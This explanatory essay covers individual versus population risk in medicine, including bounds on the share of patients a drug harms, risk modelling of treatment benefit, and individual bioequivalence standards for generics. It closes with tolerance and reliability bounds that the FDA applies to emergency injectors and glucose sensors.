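Some philosophers think a risk can belong to an individual, regardless of what happens to anyone else. Karl Popper called this a propensity. On his view, a coin has a propensity to land heads when tossed, much as arsenic has a propensity to kill anyone who eats it. Dawid objects that nobody has explained how to measure a propensity except by counting how often the event occurs in similar cases, which leads back to reference classes.

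If the insurer matched Sam on more and more characteristics, his risk might settle at a fixed value, which Dawid calls the "deep" risk. Dawid sees little evidence that this value exists, and the insurer would run out of matching people long before finding out. With enough detail, the value might even become 0 or 1, just as someone who knew the position and speed of every molecule in a coin, a thumb and the surrounding air might be able to predict the toss.

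Researchers have mistakenly put confidence intervals around one person's risk. Dawid discusses an example from a paper by Hart, Michie and Cooke on predicting violence. For a card game that the player wins 75% of the time, they calculated a 95% interval of 12% to 99% for the chance of winning a single deal. But that chance is exactly 75%, since we know the contents of the pack. The player will either win or lose, and no interval is needed to describe that. A confidence interval should be wide when we have little data about a rate, not when a single outcome is hard to predict.

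Dawid then tries the opposite approach, starting with a forecaster who gives a probability for each individual case and considering how we could check these forecasts against what happens. A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain on many days should see rain on about 30% of them. This test is too easy by itself, because a forecaster in a place where half the days are wet could pass by announcing 50% every day. Dawid therefore requires the forecasts to match the frequencies in every subset of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

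Two forecasters who have the same information and both meet this requirement must end up giving almost the same forecasts. Forecasters with different information can both meet it and still disagree, so a valid individual risk depends on what the forecaster knows. A doctor can correctly tell a patient that their risk is 1% before a test and 20% after a positive result. Dawid thinks there is no "objective" individual risk for these figures to estimate.

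Dawid's result determines the forecasts only in the long run, so it does not settle the right figure for any one person, and no method can guarantee forecasts that will pass the test. The more detailed the information, the harder the forecasts are to check. Dawid suggests that it may be worth using only a few simple characteristics, because we can test the resulting risks, even though they are less specific.

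### Whether the drug makes the difference

A patient who dies after taking a drug may have died because of it, or might have died anyway. Nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated, which Rekkas and colleagues call the fundamental problem of causal inference, but a trial can still limit the possibilities.

Suppose that 10% of untreated patients die and 8% of treated patients do. Ignore sampling error, and assume that each patient has a definite outcome under each option. Let *h* be the share of patients who would die only if treated, which is the share harmed by treatment. Let *s* be the share who would die only if untreated, and *b* the share who would die either way. Then

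*b* + *h* = 8%

*b* + *s* = 10%.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *s* = *h* + 2%. None of these shares can be negative, so *h* lies between 0% and 8%, and *s* lies between 2% and 10%. The table shows the two extremes, which would produce identical trial results.

| What would happen to the patient | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dies either way | 8% | 0% |
| Dies only if untreated (saved) | 2% | 10% |
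| Dies only if treated (killed) | 0% | 8% |
| Survives either way | 90% | 82% |

In general, if *p*₁ is the death rate with treatment and *p*₀ the rate without it,

max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) ≤ *h* ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀).

A larger trial would not narrow the range from 0% to 8%. It would give more precise estimates of the 8% and the 10%, but the range already assumes that we know both exactly.

For some harms, the range is a single value. The severe reaction in the earlier example never occurs without the drug, so *p*₀ is zero and the share harmed equals the reaction rate. The share is harder to determine for harms that have other causes, such as deaths and heart attacks, because a drug can prevent some while causing others.

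Investigators can narrow the range by measuring relevant characteristics before treatment. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients are very ill, and that 80 of these would die if untreated and 60 if treated. Among the other 900, 20 would die if none were treated, and 20 if all were. The totals are still 100 deaths without the drug and 80 with it, or 10% and 8%. But only 20 of the very ill would survive untreated, so the drug can kill at most 20 of them. It can also kill at most 20 of the others, because only 20 of them would die if treated. The upper limit on the share of patients harmed therefore falls from 8% to 4%.

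A different characteristic could raise the lower limit. If 500 of the 1,000 patients have a gene variant, and the drug increases deaths among them from 10 to 40 while reducing deaths among the rest from 90 to 40, the totals are again the same, but the drug must now kill at least 30 people, or 3%. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) gives the general formulas and shows that the upper and lower limits are equal only if, in every group of patients, doctors could predict the outcome under at least one of the options with certainty, which is rare in medicine.

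### Should the share harmed guide treatment?

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue that a patient's decision should take into account how a drug affects individuals, not just its average effect. They describe a trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. These results could mean that the drug has no effect on survival, or that it saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. Suppose the drug also gives temporary pain relief. Mueller and Pearl expect everybody to want it if it has no effect on survival. If it saves some patients and kills others, they expect those with no urgent need for relief to be scared off.

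They also show that records of patients' own treatment choices can narrow the range, sometimes to a single value. In their main example, which is invented, a trial finds that 49% of both men and women survive with a drug and 21% without it. From the trial alone, the share harmed could be anything from 0% to 21%. A survey of ordinary use then finds that 70% of men choose the drug, and that the survival rate is 70% both for men who choose it and for men who don't.

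The men who choose the drug and survive make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. This equals the share of men who survived on the drug in the trial, so the men who avoid the drug would all have died on it. Without it, 70% of them survive, which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. The drug would therefore kill 21% of men, and similar reasoning shows that it would save 49%. Among women, only 27% of those who choose the drug survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it. With these figures, the drug would save 28% of women and kill none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take it without hesitation, while a man has a real decision to make.

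Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". They think a doctor should use whatever is known about the patient to predict the outcome under each option, then choose the option with the better prediction. A man has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and 21% without it, so by this rule he should take it. If doctors instead gave the drug only when the chance of saving a patient was more than three times the chance of killing him, they would withhold it from men, because the 49% chance of saving a man is less than three times the 21% chance of killing him. Only 21% of men would then survive. If the aim is to maximise survival, no rule that uses the same information can do better than Dawid and Senn's, so more patients can be expected to die whenever another rule leads to a different choice.

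Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, agree that a policy based on counterfactual harm would generally lead to more deaths. They also question whether such a policy fits naturally with medical ethics and the law. But they regard the choice of what to value as highly subjective, and this seems to be the main disagreement. The share saved minus the share harmed always equals the difference in survival, which for men is 49% − 21% = 28%. Dawid and Senn's rule is therefore a special case of Mueller and Pearl's in which harm gets no extra weight, as *Quantifying Harm* (2022) points out.

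The disagreement is about whether a death the drug causes is worse than a death it could have prevented. In the pain-relief example, each patient has a 10% chance of dying with or without the drug, whichever account of the drug is true. Patients who care only about whether they live have no reason to care which account is true. A doctor who takes "first, do no harm" literally might care a great deal, but should recognise that acting on that principle can lead to more deaths.

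Dawid and Senn could also use Mueller and Pearl's survey. If doctors let each man choose, 70% of men would survive, compared with 49% if everyone took the drug. Among men who want the drug, 70% survive with it and none without it, while among men who don't want it, 70% survive without it and none with it. These are ordinary survival rates in two reference classes, and a doctor can act on them without considering what would have happened to anyone under the other option. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud object that Mueller and Pearl used the survey only in the analysis they favoured. They report a proof that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two kinds of analysis, given the same data, always agree about whether a treatment is harmful.

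Real data are unlikely to support the calculation. It requires the people in the trial and the survey to be alike, and to respond to a drug in the same way whether they choose it or are assigned it. Dawid and Senn cite TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The protocols were nearly identical, but the patients in the two groups of centres differed in important ways from the start, and outcomes differed between the groups even for patients taking lumiracoxib. A trial and a market survey would usually have much less in common. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that recruitment criteria and patients' expectations make trial and survey data hard to combine, and they assume ideal studies for simplicity.

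Dawid and Senn have a more basic objection. If chance affects who survives, a patient may have no definite outcome under the option they did not take. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) shows that, without further assumptions, the limits on the share harmed stay exactly the same when outcomes are random in this way. The range from 0% to 8% therefore does not depend on assuming that the body is deterministic.

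Suppose that the patients in the 10% and 8% example are all alike and that only chance decides which of them die. In Watson and Beckers's model, the outcomes with and without treatment are then independent, so the share harmed, meaning those who would die only if treated, is 0.08 × 0.90 = 7.2%. Yet the treatment reduces every patient's risk from 10% to 8%, so a doctor who withheld it because it "kills" 7.2% of patients would make them all worse off. This is a strong reason not to choose a treatment by the share harmed alone.

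The share harmed may be more useful to researchers. If the drug in that example kills nobody, then 8% of patients die whether or not they take it, and testing to choose who gets it couldn't lower the death rate further. If it kills 8% and saves 10%, a perfect test could prevent every death. Mueller and Pearl make a similar point about the men in their example, 70% of whom would survive if doctors had a marker for those the drug would kill. Such tests can work only if doctors can detect something before treatment that predicts whom the drug will kill, which they can't if the deaths are due to chance.

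### Predicting benefit from baseline risk

In 2020 an expert panel funded by the US Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute published advice on using trial results for individual patients. Its PATH (Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity) statement recommends that investigators predict each patient's baseline risk, the chance of a bad outcome based on characteristics recorded before treatment, and then report the benefit at each level of risk. Investigators can do this without knowing the share of patients harmed.

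The panel recommended this method, called risk modelling, whenever a trial finds an overall effect. It emphasised absolute benefit, which is how many percentage points treatment changes a patient's risk by, because it matters more to a patient's decision than the relative reduction. Patients who start with a higher risk tend to gain more, as with artesunate in severe malaria. Doctors can sometimes estimate a patient's absolute benefit without a new trial. In a study of the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin described by Rekkas and colleagues, investigators took each person's risk of heart disease from an existing score and multiplied it by the average relative reduction found in trials.

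Steyerberg, Kent and van Klaveren (2021), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*, applied the method to GUSTO-I, a trial of two clot-dissolving drugs in 30,510 people with heart attacks. Within 30 days, 6.3% of patients given tPA died, compared with 7.3% of those given streptokinase, so the average benefit of tPA was 1 percentage point. They predicted each patient's risk from six characteristics and divided the patients into quarters by risk. The benefit was 0.2 points in the lowest-risk quarter and 2.4 in the highest. To prevent one death, doctors would have to give tPA instead of streptokinase to about 500 patients in the lowest-risk quarter, but to only about 42 in the highest. They found no clear sign that the relative effect of tPA varied between patients, so differences in baseline risk could account for the differences in benefit.

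The panel preferred a risk model that other researchers had already validated on other patients. If none exists, investigators can build one from the trial itself, using both treatment groups and ignoring which treatment each patient received. Rekkas and colleagues report that models built only on the untreated group can exaggerate the differences between patients. Such a model partly fits chance outcomes in that group, so it tends to assign high risks to the kinds of untreated patient who happened to do badly. Treated patients with the same predicted risk did not share that bad luck, which makes the treatment look better than it is.

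The panel was more cautious about effect modelling, in which investigators directly estimate how the treatment effect varies with patients' characteristics. Effect modelling can reveal that a drug works differently in people with a particular gene or disease, which a single risk score might miss. But investigators who test many characteristics are likely to find some differences by chance.

*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH statement and analysed data from 162 trials. The 31 risk-modelling analyses in these reports produced 23 claims that treatment effects varied between patients, and the reviewers judged 87% of them credible. The 41 effect-modelling analyses produced 31 such claims, of which the reviewers judged only 32% credible. In 24 of the 65 reports, the credible findings were large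 enough to justify different treatment for different patients.

The gap is partly due to the criteria, under which an analysis rates higher if it tests few characteristics and there was good reason to expect a difference. A risk model tests one combined score, while the effect models tested a median of 17 characteristics, and only 10 of the 41 effect models were checked against other data. David Kent, a lead author of the PATH statement, was one of the reviewers. The review covers only researchers who cited the statement, so it does not show how often trialists in general use these methods. Even in this group, only 25 of the 48 reports on trials with a positive overall result included the risk model that the panel recommends.

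Risk modelling can also suggest that a treatment helps some patients and harms others when the average shows no clear effect. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* (Huber, Beilstein and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from 3,010 of the 3,035 patients in the Third International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned stroke patients to alteplase (another name for tPA) or a comparison group between 2000 and 2011. The outcome was being alive and independent after six months, which 35.7% of patients achieved. The treatment groups differed by only 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval ±3.4 points), so there was no clear overall effect.

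Huber and colleagues then predicted each patient's chance of a good outcome from characteristics such as age and stroke severity, ignoring which treatment the patient received. The effect of alteplase varied with this prediction by more than chance would readily explain (*P* = 0.0003). They interpret the results as possible benefit for patients with a poor outlook and possible harm for the quarter with the best outlook.

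These results are more a reason for further study than a guide to treatment. Each quarter contains only about 750 patients, and Huber and colleagues built their risk model from the same trial. The PATH panel also advised caution when a trial shows no overall effect, because a higher baseline risk does not then imply a larger benefit. If the drug's effect really varied in this trial, it would have to have helped some groups and harmed others. Huber and colleagues argue that there was reason to expect this with alteplase, but their main purpose was to illustrate the method.

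### Varied outcomes and varied responses

Patients who take the same drug can have different outcomes even if the drug works equally well for all of them. Suppose a migraine drug brings relief to 70% of patients in a trial that treats one attack each. Perhaps 70% of patients always get relief and 30% never do, or perhaps every patient gets relief in 70% of attacks. In the second case, a genetic test could not separate "responders" from "non-responders", because there would be no such groups.

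Investigators can find out whether people differ in how often they get relief on the drug by treating the same patients again, as with the severe reactions to the invented drug. To find out whether people differ in how much the drug helps, investigators also need to know how the same patients do without it.

They can learn this from a crossover trial, in which each patient takes both treatments at different times and in random order. A single crossover is not enough, because the difference between a patient's two results also includes ordinary variation from one day to the next. If investigators repeat the whole comparison, they can write patient *i*'s two differences as

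*d*₁ = τ + *u*ᵢ + *e*₁

*d*₂ = τ + *u*ᵢ + *e*₂,

where τ is the average effect, *u*ᵢ is the amount by which this patient's lasting response differs from the average, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are day-to-day variation. If *u*ᵢ varies between patients, those with a large first difference will tend to have a large second one. If the two differences are unrelated, the trial has found no evidence of lasting differences in response.

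Dawid and Senn cite a study in which Shumaker and Metzler used a double crossover of this kind to compare two versions of a drug. They measured each person's exposure, the amount of drug in the blood over time. They found no evidence that the ratio of exposures between the two versions differed from person to person, which bears on whether an individual patient can safely switch. Dawid and Senn add that the average ratio across all the subjects was a better estimate of any one subject's ratio than that subject's own measurements.

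The group average can predict a patient's response better than the patient's own measurement, even when patients do differ. Suppose that lasting responses vary between patients with a standard deviation of 1 unit, while day-to-day variation adds an error with a standard deviation of 3 units to each patient's measured difference. A doctor who uses the group average for everyone will have a typical error of 1 unit, compared with 3 units when using each patient's own single measurement. The best estimate combines the two, but with these numbers it gives the patient's own measurement a weight of only 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The weight increases as the patient repeats the comparison, because the day-to-day variation averages out.

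Repeated crossovers work best when the condition is long-term and stable, such as migraine or high blood pressure, and the treatment's effects wear off. Even then, they estimate a person's average response over many occasions and cannot show what would have happened on a particular day with the other treatment. Investigators cannot use them when the outcome is death, so for a drug that may both cause and prevent deaths they have to compare groups of patients.

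## Certifying a share of individuals instead of an average

When a drug's patent expires, other companies can sell copies of it, called generics. They don't have to repeat the original clinical trials if they show that the copy puts about the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood as the brand does. Most of these studies are crossover trials, in which each person takes both products. For about 20 years, the FDA and academic statisticians tried to use such studies to certify that two products were alike for most individuals, not only on average. The FDA eventually gave up on this for generic drugs, but it expects similar guarantees for some medical devices.

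### Average bioequivalence

Two products are bioequivalent if the active ingredient reaches the blood at a similar rate and in a similar amount. *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* (Tóthfalusi, Endrényi and Chow, 2014) describes the usual study, in which 18 to 60 healthy volunteers take both the generic and the brand-name product, half starting with each. Investigators take blood samples after each dose to determine the volunteer's exposure, which is the total amount of drug in the blood over time, and the peak concentration.

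The investigators then divide the average exposure on the generic by the average on the brand and calculate a 90% confidence interval for this ratio. The generic passes if the whole interval lies between 80% and 125%. Because 80% is 1/1.25, it makes no difference which average is divided by the other. A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error at each end, so the company has to show at that error rate that the average exposure is not too low, and at the same rate that it is not too high.

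The whole interval must fit within the limits, so in practice a generic can't deliver as little as 20% less drug than the brand, although people sometimes take the limits to allow that. Suppose 24 volunteers take part and a person's exposure varies by about 20% from one dose to the next. The interval then extends about 10% on either side of the estimated ratio, so the estimate has to be between about 88% and 113%.

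This is a two-layer claim about an average, and it can be true when the products differ for everybody. Imagine that half of all people get 40% more drug from the generic than from the brand, and that the other half get 29% less. The two groups cancel out (1.40 × 0.71 ≈ 1), so the ratio of the averages is 100%. With the same variation between doses, a study of 60 volunteers would almost certainly find the products bioequivalent, although nobody's own ratio is within the limits. (The averages here are geometric means, which statisticians use because they are comparing ratios.)

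### The 75/75 rule

In the early 1980s the FDA tried to take individuals into account directly with its 75/75 rule, which required at least 75% of the volunteers to have an exposure on the generic between 75% and 125% of their exposure on the brand. In *Consideration of Individual Bioequivalence*, Anderson and Hauck (1990) thought it was sound to look at each person's ratio of the two exposures, but that nobody should ever use the rule as it stood.

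They objected that the FDA had set a minimum for the share of volunteers in range, not for the share of the population. In a study of 20 people, 15 had to be in range. With that result, investigators can be 95% confident only that at least 54% of the population would be in range. If the true share were 60%, a generic would still pass about one study in eight.

The rule could also fail good products. A person's exposure to a drug varies from dose to dose, even when the doses come from the same packet. If it varies by about 30%, two doses of the brand would give exposures within 25% of each other in only about 45% of people, so the brand would nearly always fail a comparison with itself. In 1988, an FDA task force recommended that the agency stop using the rule.

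### Starting a drug and switching products

Anderson and Hauck pointed out that patients receive a generic in two situations. A new patient has never taken the drug, so the doctor can rely only on population figures. An established patient may have spent months having their dose of the brand adjusted until their epilepsy was under control. If a pharmacist then gives them a generic, what matters is how much their own exposure changes. Statisticians came to call a generic "prescribable" if it is suitable for new patients and "switchable" if it is suitable for established ones.

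Average bioequivalence is not enough to make a product switchable. Anderson and Hauck assumed that two products gave identical ranges of exposure across the population, then calculated the share of people whose average exposures on the two would be within 20% of each other. The share was 51% when exposure varied between people by 30% and each person's exposures on the two products were only moderately related (a correlation of 0.5). It was nearly 100% with 15% variation and a correlation of 0.9. Investigators cannot tell from the standard study which of these cases they are in.

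They proposed a replacement for the 75/75 rule called the Test of Individual Equivalence Ratios. The regulator first chooses a range for the ratio and a minimum share of the population that must be within it. The investigators count the volunteers in range, then work out how often they would see at least that many if the true share were only the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 75% and there are 24 volunteers. Then

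P(21 or more in range) ≈ 11.5%

P(22 or more in range) ≈ 4.0%.

With a 5% error rate, the generic therefore needs 22 successes out of 24, whereas the 75/75 rule required only 18. A regulator who sees 22 can claim, with 95% confidence, that more than 75% of people are in range. The confidence level works as it does for average bioequivalence, but the claim is about a share of individuals instead of an average.

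Supporting such a claim can require many more volunteers. If the two products are equivalent for 95% of people, the company needs 25 volunteers for an 80% chance of passing. If they are equivalent for 90%, it needs 48, and for 80% it needs 461. Most studies at the time had between 12 and 24. Anderson and Hauck had no sympathy for complaints about the larger numbers and thought investigators should choose the sample size only after deciding what they needed to show.

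They applied the method to a published study of two forms of the antibiotic erythromycin, whose investigators had claimed bioequivalence. Only 5 of the 18 volunteers had exposures to the two forms that were within 18% of each other. On that evidence, the share of the population within that range could be as low as 12%.

Anderson and Hauck acknowledged that, because each volunteer takes each product only once, ordinary variation between doses can push a ratio outside the range and make it harder for a good generic to pass. The test also discards information, since a ratio just outside the range counts the same as one far outside it. Anderson and Hauck hoped for further work on the subject.

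### The FDA's formula

FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) set out a different method, which compares how much a dose of the generic differs from a dose of the brand with how much two doses of the brand differ from each other, all within the same person. A patient already lives with the difference between brand doses, so switching to the generic should be acceptable if the difference between generic and brand is not much larger.

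The generic meets the FDA's criterion for individual bioequivalence if

[(μ_T − μ_R)² + σ_D² + (σ_WT² − σ_WR²)] / σ² ≤ θ.

All quantities are on a logarithmic scale. T is the test product (here the generic), and R is the reference product (the brand).

- μ_T − μ_R is the difference between the average exposures. Average bioequivalence limits only this term.
- σ_D² measures how much the generic-to-brand difference varies from person to person. It is zero if switching changes everybody's exposure by the same proportion. If the averages are equal, a σ_D of 0.136 means that about 10% of people have average exposures outside the 80–125% range, and 0.174 means that about 20% do.
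- σ_WT² − σ_WR² is the difference between the products in how much a person's exposure varies from dose to dose. It is negative if the generic is more consistent.
- σ² is the brand's own dose-to-dose variance, σ_WR², or 0.04 if that is larger. Dividing by it gives more leeway to copies of brands that are themselves inconsistent.
- θ is the limit. The FDA's recommended constants give [(ln 1.25)² + 0.05]/0.04, or about 2.5. The 0.05 consists of an allowance of 0.03 for σ_D² and 0.02 for the difference in dose-to-dose variance.

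Investigators had to show that a 95% upper confidence bound for the left-hand side did not exceed θ. They needed a repeated crossover to separate lasting differences from variation between doses. The FDA recommended a four-period design, in which each volunteer took both products twice, but also allowed a three-period design, in which they took one product twice and the other once.

A generic that gives everybody 20% more exposure than the brand can score better than an exact copy if its effect varies less from dose to dose. The first term for this generic is (ln 1.2)² ≈ 0.033, and σ_D² is zero. If its dose-to-dose standard deviation is 0.2 and the brand's is 0.3, the variance term is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. The numerator is then about −0.017, which is lower, and therefore better, than an exact copy's score of zero.

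Suppose people also differ in how the switch affects them, with σ_D² at 0.03. The numerator rises to 0.013 and the score to about 0.15, still far below the limit of 2.5. Yet for about 42% of people, average exposure on the generic would fall outside 80–125% of their exposure on the brand. Regulators could have certified this product as individually bioequivalent, although it would probably have failed the ordinary test of averages.

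Some trade-off between the terms is reasonable, because a more consistent product is better for patients. By the FDA's measure, a dose of this generic is typically hardly further from a dose of the brand than two doses of the brand are from each other (0.193 compared with 0.18, both as squared distances). But the formula treats differences between doses as interchangeable with a lasting difference between the products. Differences between doses largely average out over a month of treatment, while a patient who gets 40% more drug from every tablet stays at the higher level.

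The FDA also required the estimated ratio of the averages to be between 80% and 125%. Without this condition, two products could have met the criterion with averages 37% apart if both had a dose-to-dose standard deviation of 0.2 and the effect of switching didn't vary between people. The FDA set no separate limit on σ_D², the term that measures how much the effect of switching varies between people.

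### Why the FDA dropped it

Schall and Endrenyi (2010), in *Bioequivalence*, report that the FDA left individual bioequivalence out of a 2003 guidance after widespread doubts about whether the method added anything to the test of averages. The method also made studies more demanding. The FDA estimated that, for a drug with a dose-to-dose standard deviation of 0.3 and modest differences between people, a company would need 42 volunteers taking two doses each (84 doses) to show average bioequivalence, and 32 volunteers taking four doses each (128 doses) to show individual bioequivalence. European regulators acknowledged the idea but never adopted it.

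Critics also argued that the method solved a problem nobody had observed. Schall and Endrenyi quote a remark that there was "no published evidence of clinical failure" with a product that had passed the test of averages. A literature search in 2000 found much the same. Schall and Endrenyi infer that average bioequivalence implies that patients can switch products.

The argument is somewhat persuasive because people were looking for failures. American brand manufacturers lose a lot of money to generics and often petition the FDA to keep them off the market, yet Schall and Endrenyi found no case of a properly approved generic that had turned out to be clinically inferior. Large enough failures can also come to light. In the early 1970s, before bioequivalence testing was routine, differences between brands of the heart drug digoxin led to reports of poisoning.

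But a failure confined to a small group of patients would be hard to notice. Suppose 100,000 people with epilepsy switch to a generic. If 5,000 of them would have had a seizure in the following months anyway, and changes in exposure to the drug cause seizures in another 200, the total rises only to 5,200 (these figures are invented). Doctors couldn't identify the 200, for the same reason that nobody can identify which patients a treatment harmed. To detect the increase reliably, investigators would need a trial with nearly 200,000 patients in each group, and no company has a reason to pay for one on an ordinary generic.

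The lack of published failures is therefore good evidence that approved generics rarely fail badly or in large numbers, but weak evidence that no minority of patients is worse off after a switch. For many drugs this hardly matters, because a 30% change in exposure has little effect on the patient. The FDA had good reason to drop the formula, since products could pass it and still be poor substitutes for many people, but the formula's flaws are not evidence that the average is an adequate replacement.

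Studies in which patients take each product repeatedly give more direct evidence. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study, EQUIGEN, which compared brand-name lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, with two generics. The three products met the criteria for both average and individual bioequivalence in 49 patients, and the investigators detected no difference in how switching affected different patients. This is reassuring about lamotrigine, but 49 patients are too few to rule out a small group who respond differently. Even if all 49 had been in range, the investigators could have claimed with 95% confidence only that at least 94% of such patients would be.

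### Drugs with a narrow margin

The case for looking at individuals is strongest for drugs such as warfarin, lithium and digoxin, where an effective dose is close to a harmful one. Regulators call these narrow therapeutic index drugs. Under one definition in American regulations, the lowest toxic concentration in the blood is less than twice the lowest effective concentration.

Many regulators simply tighten the limits on the average. The European Medicines Agency requires the interval for total exposure to lie between 90% and 111%, and Canada sets the limits at 90% and 112%. The FDA uses a more elaborate method for selected drugs. As Liu and colleagues describe it, volunteers take both products twice, and the generic has to pass three tests:

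- The difference between the averages must be small in relation to the brand's own variation from dose to dose.
- The 90% interval for the ratio of the averages must lie between 80% and 125%.
- The generic's dose-to-dose standard deviation must be no more than 2.5 times the brand's, judged by the upper confidence bound.

These tests use much of the 2001 formula, but a generic has to pass each of them separately, so it can no longer make up for a large difference in the averages by being more consistent. The FDA now controls the average and the variation between doses, but none of the tests limits σ_D², which measures how differently people respond to a switch. The four-period design would let investigators estimate σ_D².

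The formula remained in the FDA's guidance long after the agency had stopped using it. The FDA's draft revision, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), noted that regulators were not using the individual approach. The final version, announced on 29 May 2026, replaced the 2001 guidance, and Liu and colleagues report that it also notes this.

A generic drug can pass the test of averages in a small study of healthy volunteers and still come into question later. After the FDA approved a generic version of tacrolimus, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, further studies indicated that the capsules might produce a higher peak concentration than the brand. The agency changed the product's rating from AB, which means it considers a generic equivalent to the brand, to BX, which means the data are insufficient to decide. The problem was with the average peak,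 so this case does not show that individuals respond differently.

Patients may also switch from one generic to another, which regulators do not test. If one generic delivers 90% of the brand's exposure and another delivers 111%, each is close to the brand, but a patient who switches from the first to the second gets 23% more drug.

For biological drugs, which living cells produce and other companies cannot copy exactly, Congress kept a standard that refers to individuals. Tóthfalusi and colleagues quote the law, under which a copy is interchangeable with the original only if it can be expected to have the same clinical result "in any given patient". The law also requires that alternating between the products be no riskier than staying on the original. Investigators can test this second condition by comparing patients who alternate with patients who do not, but the result is another average.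 No trial can establish the first condition for every patient, so regulators have to base what they "expect" on evidence about groups and about how similar the products are.

### Tests without a failure

A tolerance bound covers at least a stated share of individual cases, with a stated confidence. Anderson and Hauck's test comes close to this, since it gives 95% confidence that more than 75% of people fall within a range. Engineers make the same kind of claim about a product's reliability, meaning the share of units that work.

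The simplest version applies when every unit passes. Suppose that a device works a share *R* of the time and that an engineer tests *n* units drawn independently. The chance that all of them work is *R*ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the reliability is at least *R*, the engineer needs enough tests that a less reliable device would get through them all at most 1 − *C* of the time. Setting *R*ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives

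*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*),

rounded up to a whole number. For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, this is ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.07, or 299 tests.

| Reliability to be shown | Tests without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 75% | 11 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to people. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that a generic was equivalent for 90% of the population would need at least 29 volunteers, and all of them would have to fall within the equivalence range. At the same confidence, an engineer trying to show 99% reliability needs 299 tests if none fail and 473 if one does.

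The formula also works for measurements. If an engineer measures how long each of 299 injectors takes to deliver a dose, the longest time is an upper tolerance bound. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of all such injectors take no longer than that. The times do not have to follow a bell curve or any other particular pattern.

### Injectors and glucose sensors

People with severe allergies carry adrenaline injectors for emergencies, when a failure could kill them. In a 2020 draft guidance, the FDA recommended that makers of emergency injectors show with 95% confidence that their devices are at least 99.999% reliable. At exactly that reliability, 10 in every million injectors would fail.

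A company cannot easily fire 300,000 injectors to show 99.999% reliability with 95% confidence. Pass-or-fail tests of the separate parts don't help. If four parts must all work, each can fail only about once in 400,000 times, and showing that would take 1.2 million tests per part. Engineers need fewer tests if they measure how far each part is from failing. Suppose a spring must push with at least 20 newtons, and a sample of 30 springs averages 32 newtons with a standard deviation of 2. The average is six standard deviations above the requirement. If spring forces follow a bell curve, about 5.5 is enough to show 99.999% reliability with 95% confidence.

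Testing 30 springs can then replace 300,000 tests, but only if the measurements follow a bell curve. If one spring in 10,000 has a crack, the true failure rate is at least ten times the limit, and a sample of 30 will almost certainly not include a cracked one. The manufacturer has to rule out such defects in other ways, such as by inspecting every spring.

The FDA's rule 21 CFR 862.1355 covers glucose sensors that can send their readings to an insulin pump. Because a pump may act on a reading without anyone checking it, the rule limits the share of inaccurate readings and not just the average error. Investigators compare the sensor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. Across the sensor's whole measuring range, the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of readings within 20% of the laboratory value must be above 87%. With 1,000 independent readings, about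 890 would have to be that close.

The FDA also set separate limits for low, middle and high readings. When the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, for example, the lower bound on the share of readings within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value must be above 85%. Good accuracy in the middle of the range therefore cannot make up for poor accuracy at low blood sugar, where an extra dose of insulin is most dangerous. No reading below 70 in the study may coincide with a laboratory value above 180, and no reading above 180 may coincide with a laboratory value below 70.

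These limits apply to the share of readings, not the share of wearers. Suppose a sensor is accurate to within 20% on 95% of readings for nine people in ten, but on only half for the tenth. The overall share is 90.5%, so with enough data the sensor could meet the 87% limit while being unreliable for one wearer in ten. Errors in readings from the same person also tend to be correlated, so 1,000 readings from 50 people provide less information than 1,000 readings from 1,000 people. Investigators who treated one person's readings as independent would overstate their confidence.

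### What makes the bounds workable

Devices are easier to test than people, mainly because engineers can see whether each test succeeds. They can observe whether an injector delivers its dose, and a laboratory can check a sensor's reading within minutes. To decide whether two products are equivalent for one person, however, investigators have to estimate a lasting difference between them from a few noisy measurements, and they cannot do this at all if the harm is death.

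Engineers also agree more easily on what counts as a failure. A spring that cannot push the needle through the skin has failed, regardless of the patient. Anderson and Hauck admitted that they did not know what range of exposures, or what share of the population, it would be reasonable to require. A 25% change in exposure might be dangerous with one drug and trivial with another.

Cost and ethics also limit testing on people more than testing on devices. A manufacturer can destroy 299 injectors in a week, and later units will resemble them because it controls the materials and the assembly. Nobody controls how people vary, and volunteers who join a study may differ from the patients who later take the drug. For nasal sprays, the FDA still uses a relative of the individual method, called population bioequivalence, to compare the average and the total variability of the spray from two products,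 but mainly with laboratory measurements rather than patients.

Even for devices, the tests must be independent and the tested units must be typical of what the company will sell. If all 299 injectors come from one good batch, they provide little evidence about the next batch. Laboratory tests also miss user errors, such as a patient holding the injector the wrong way round.

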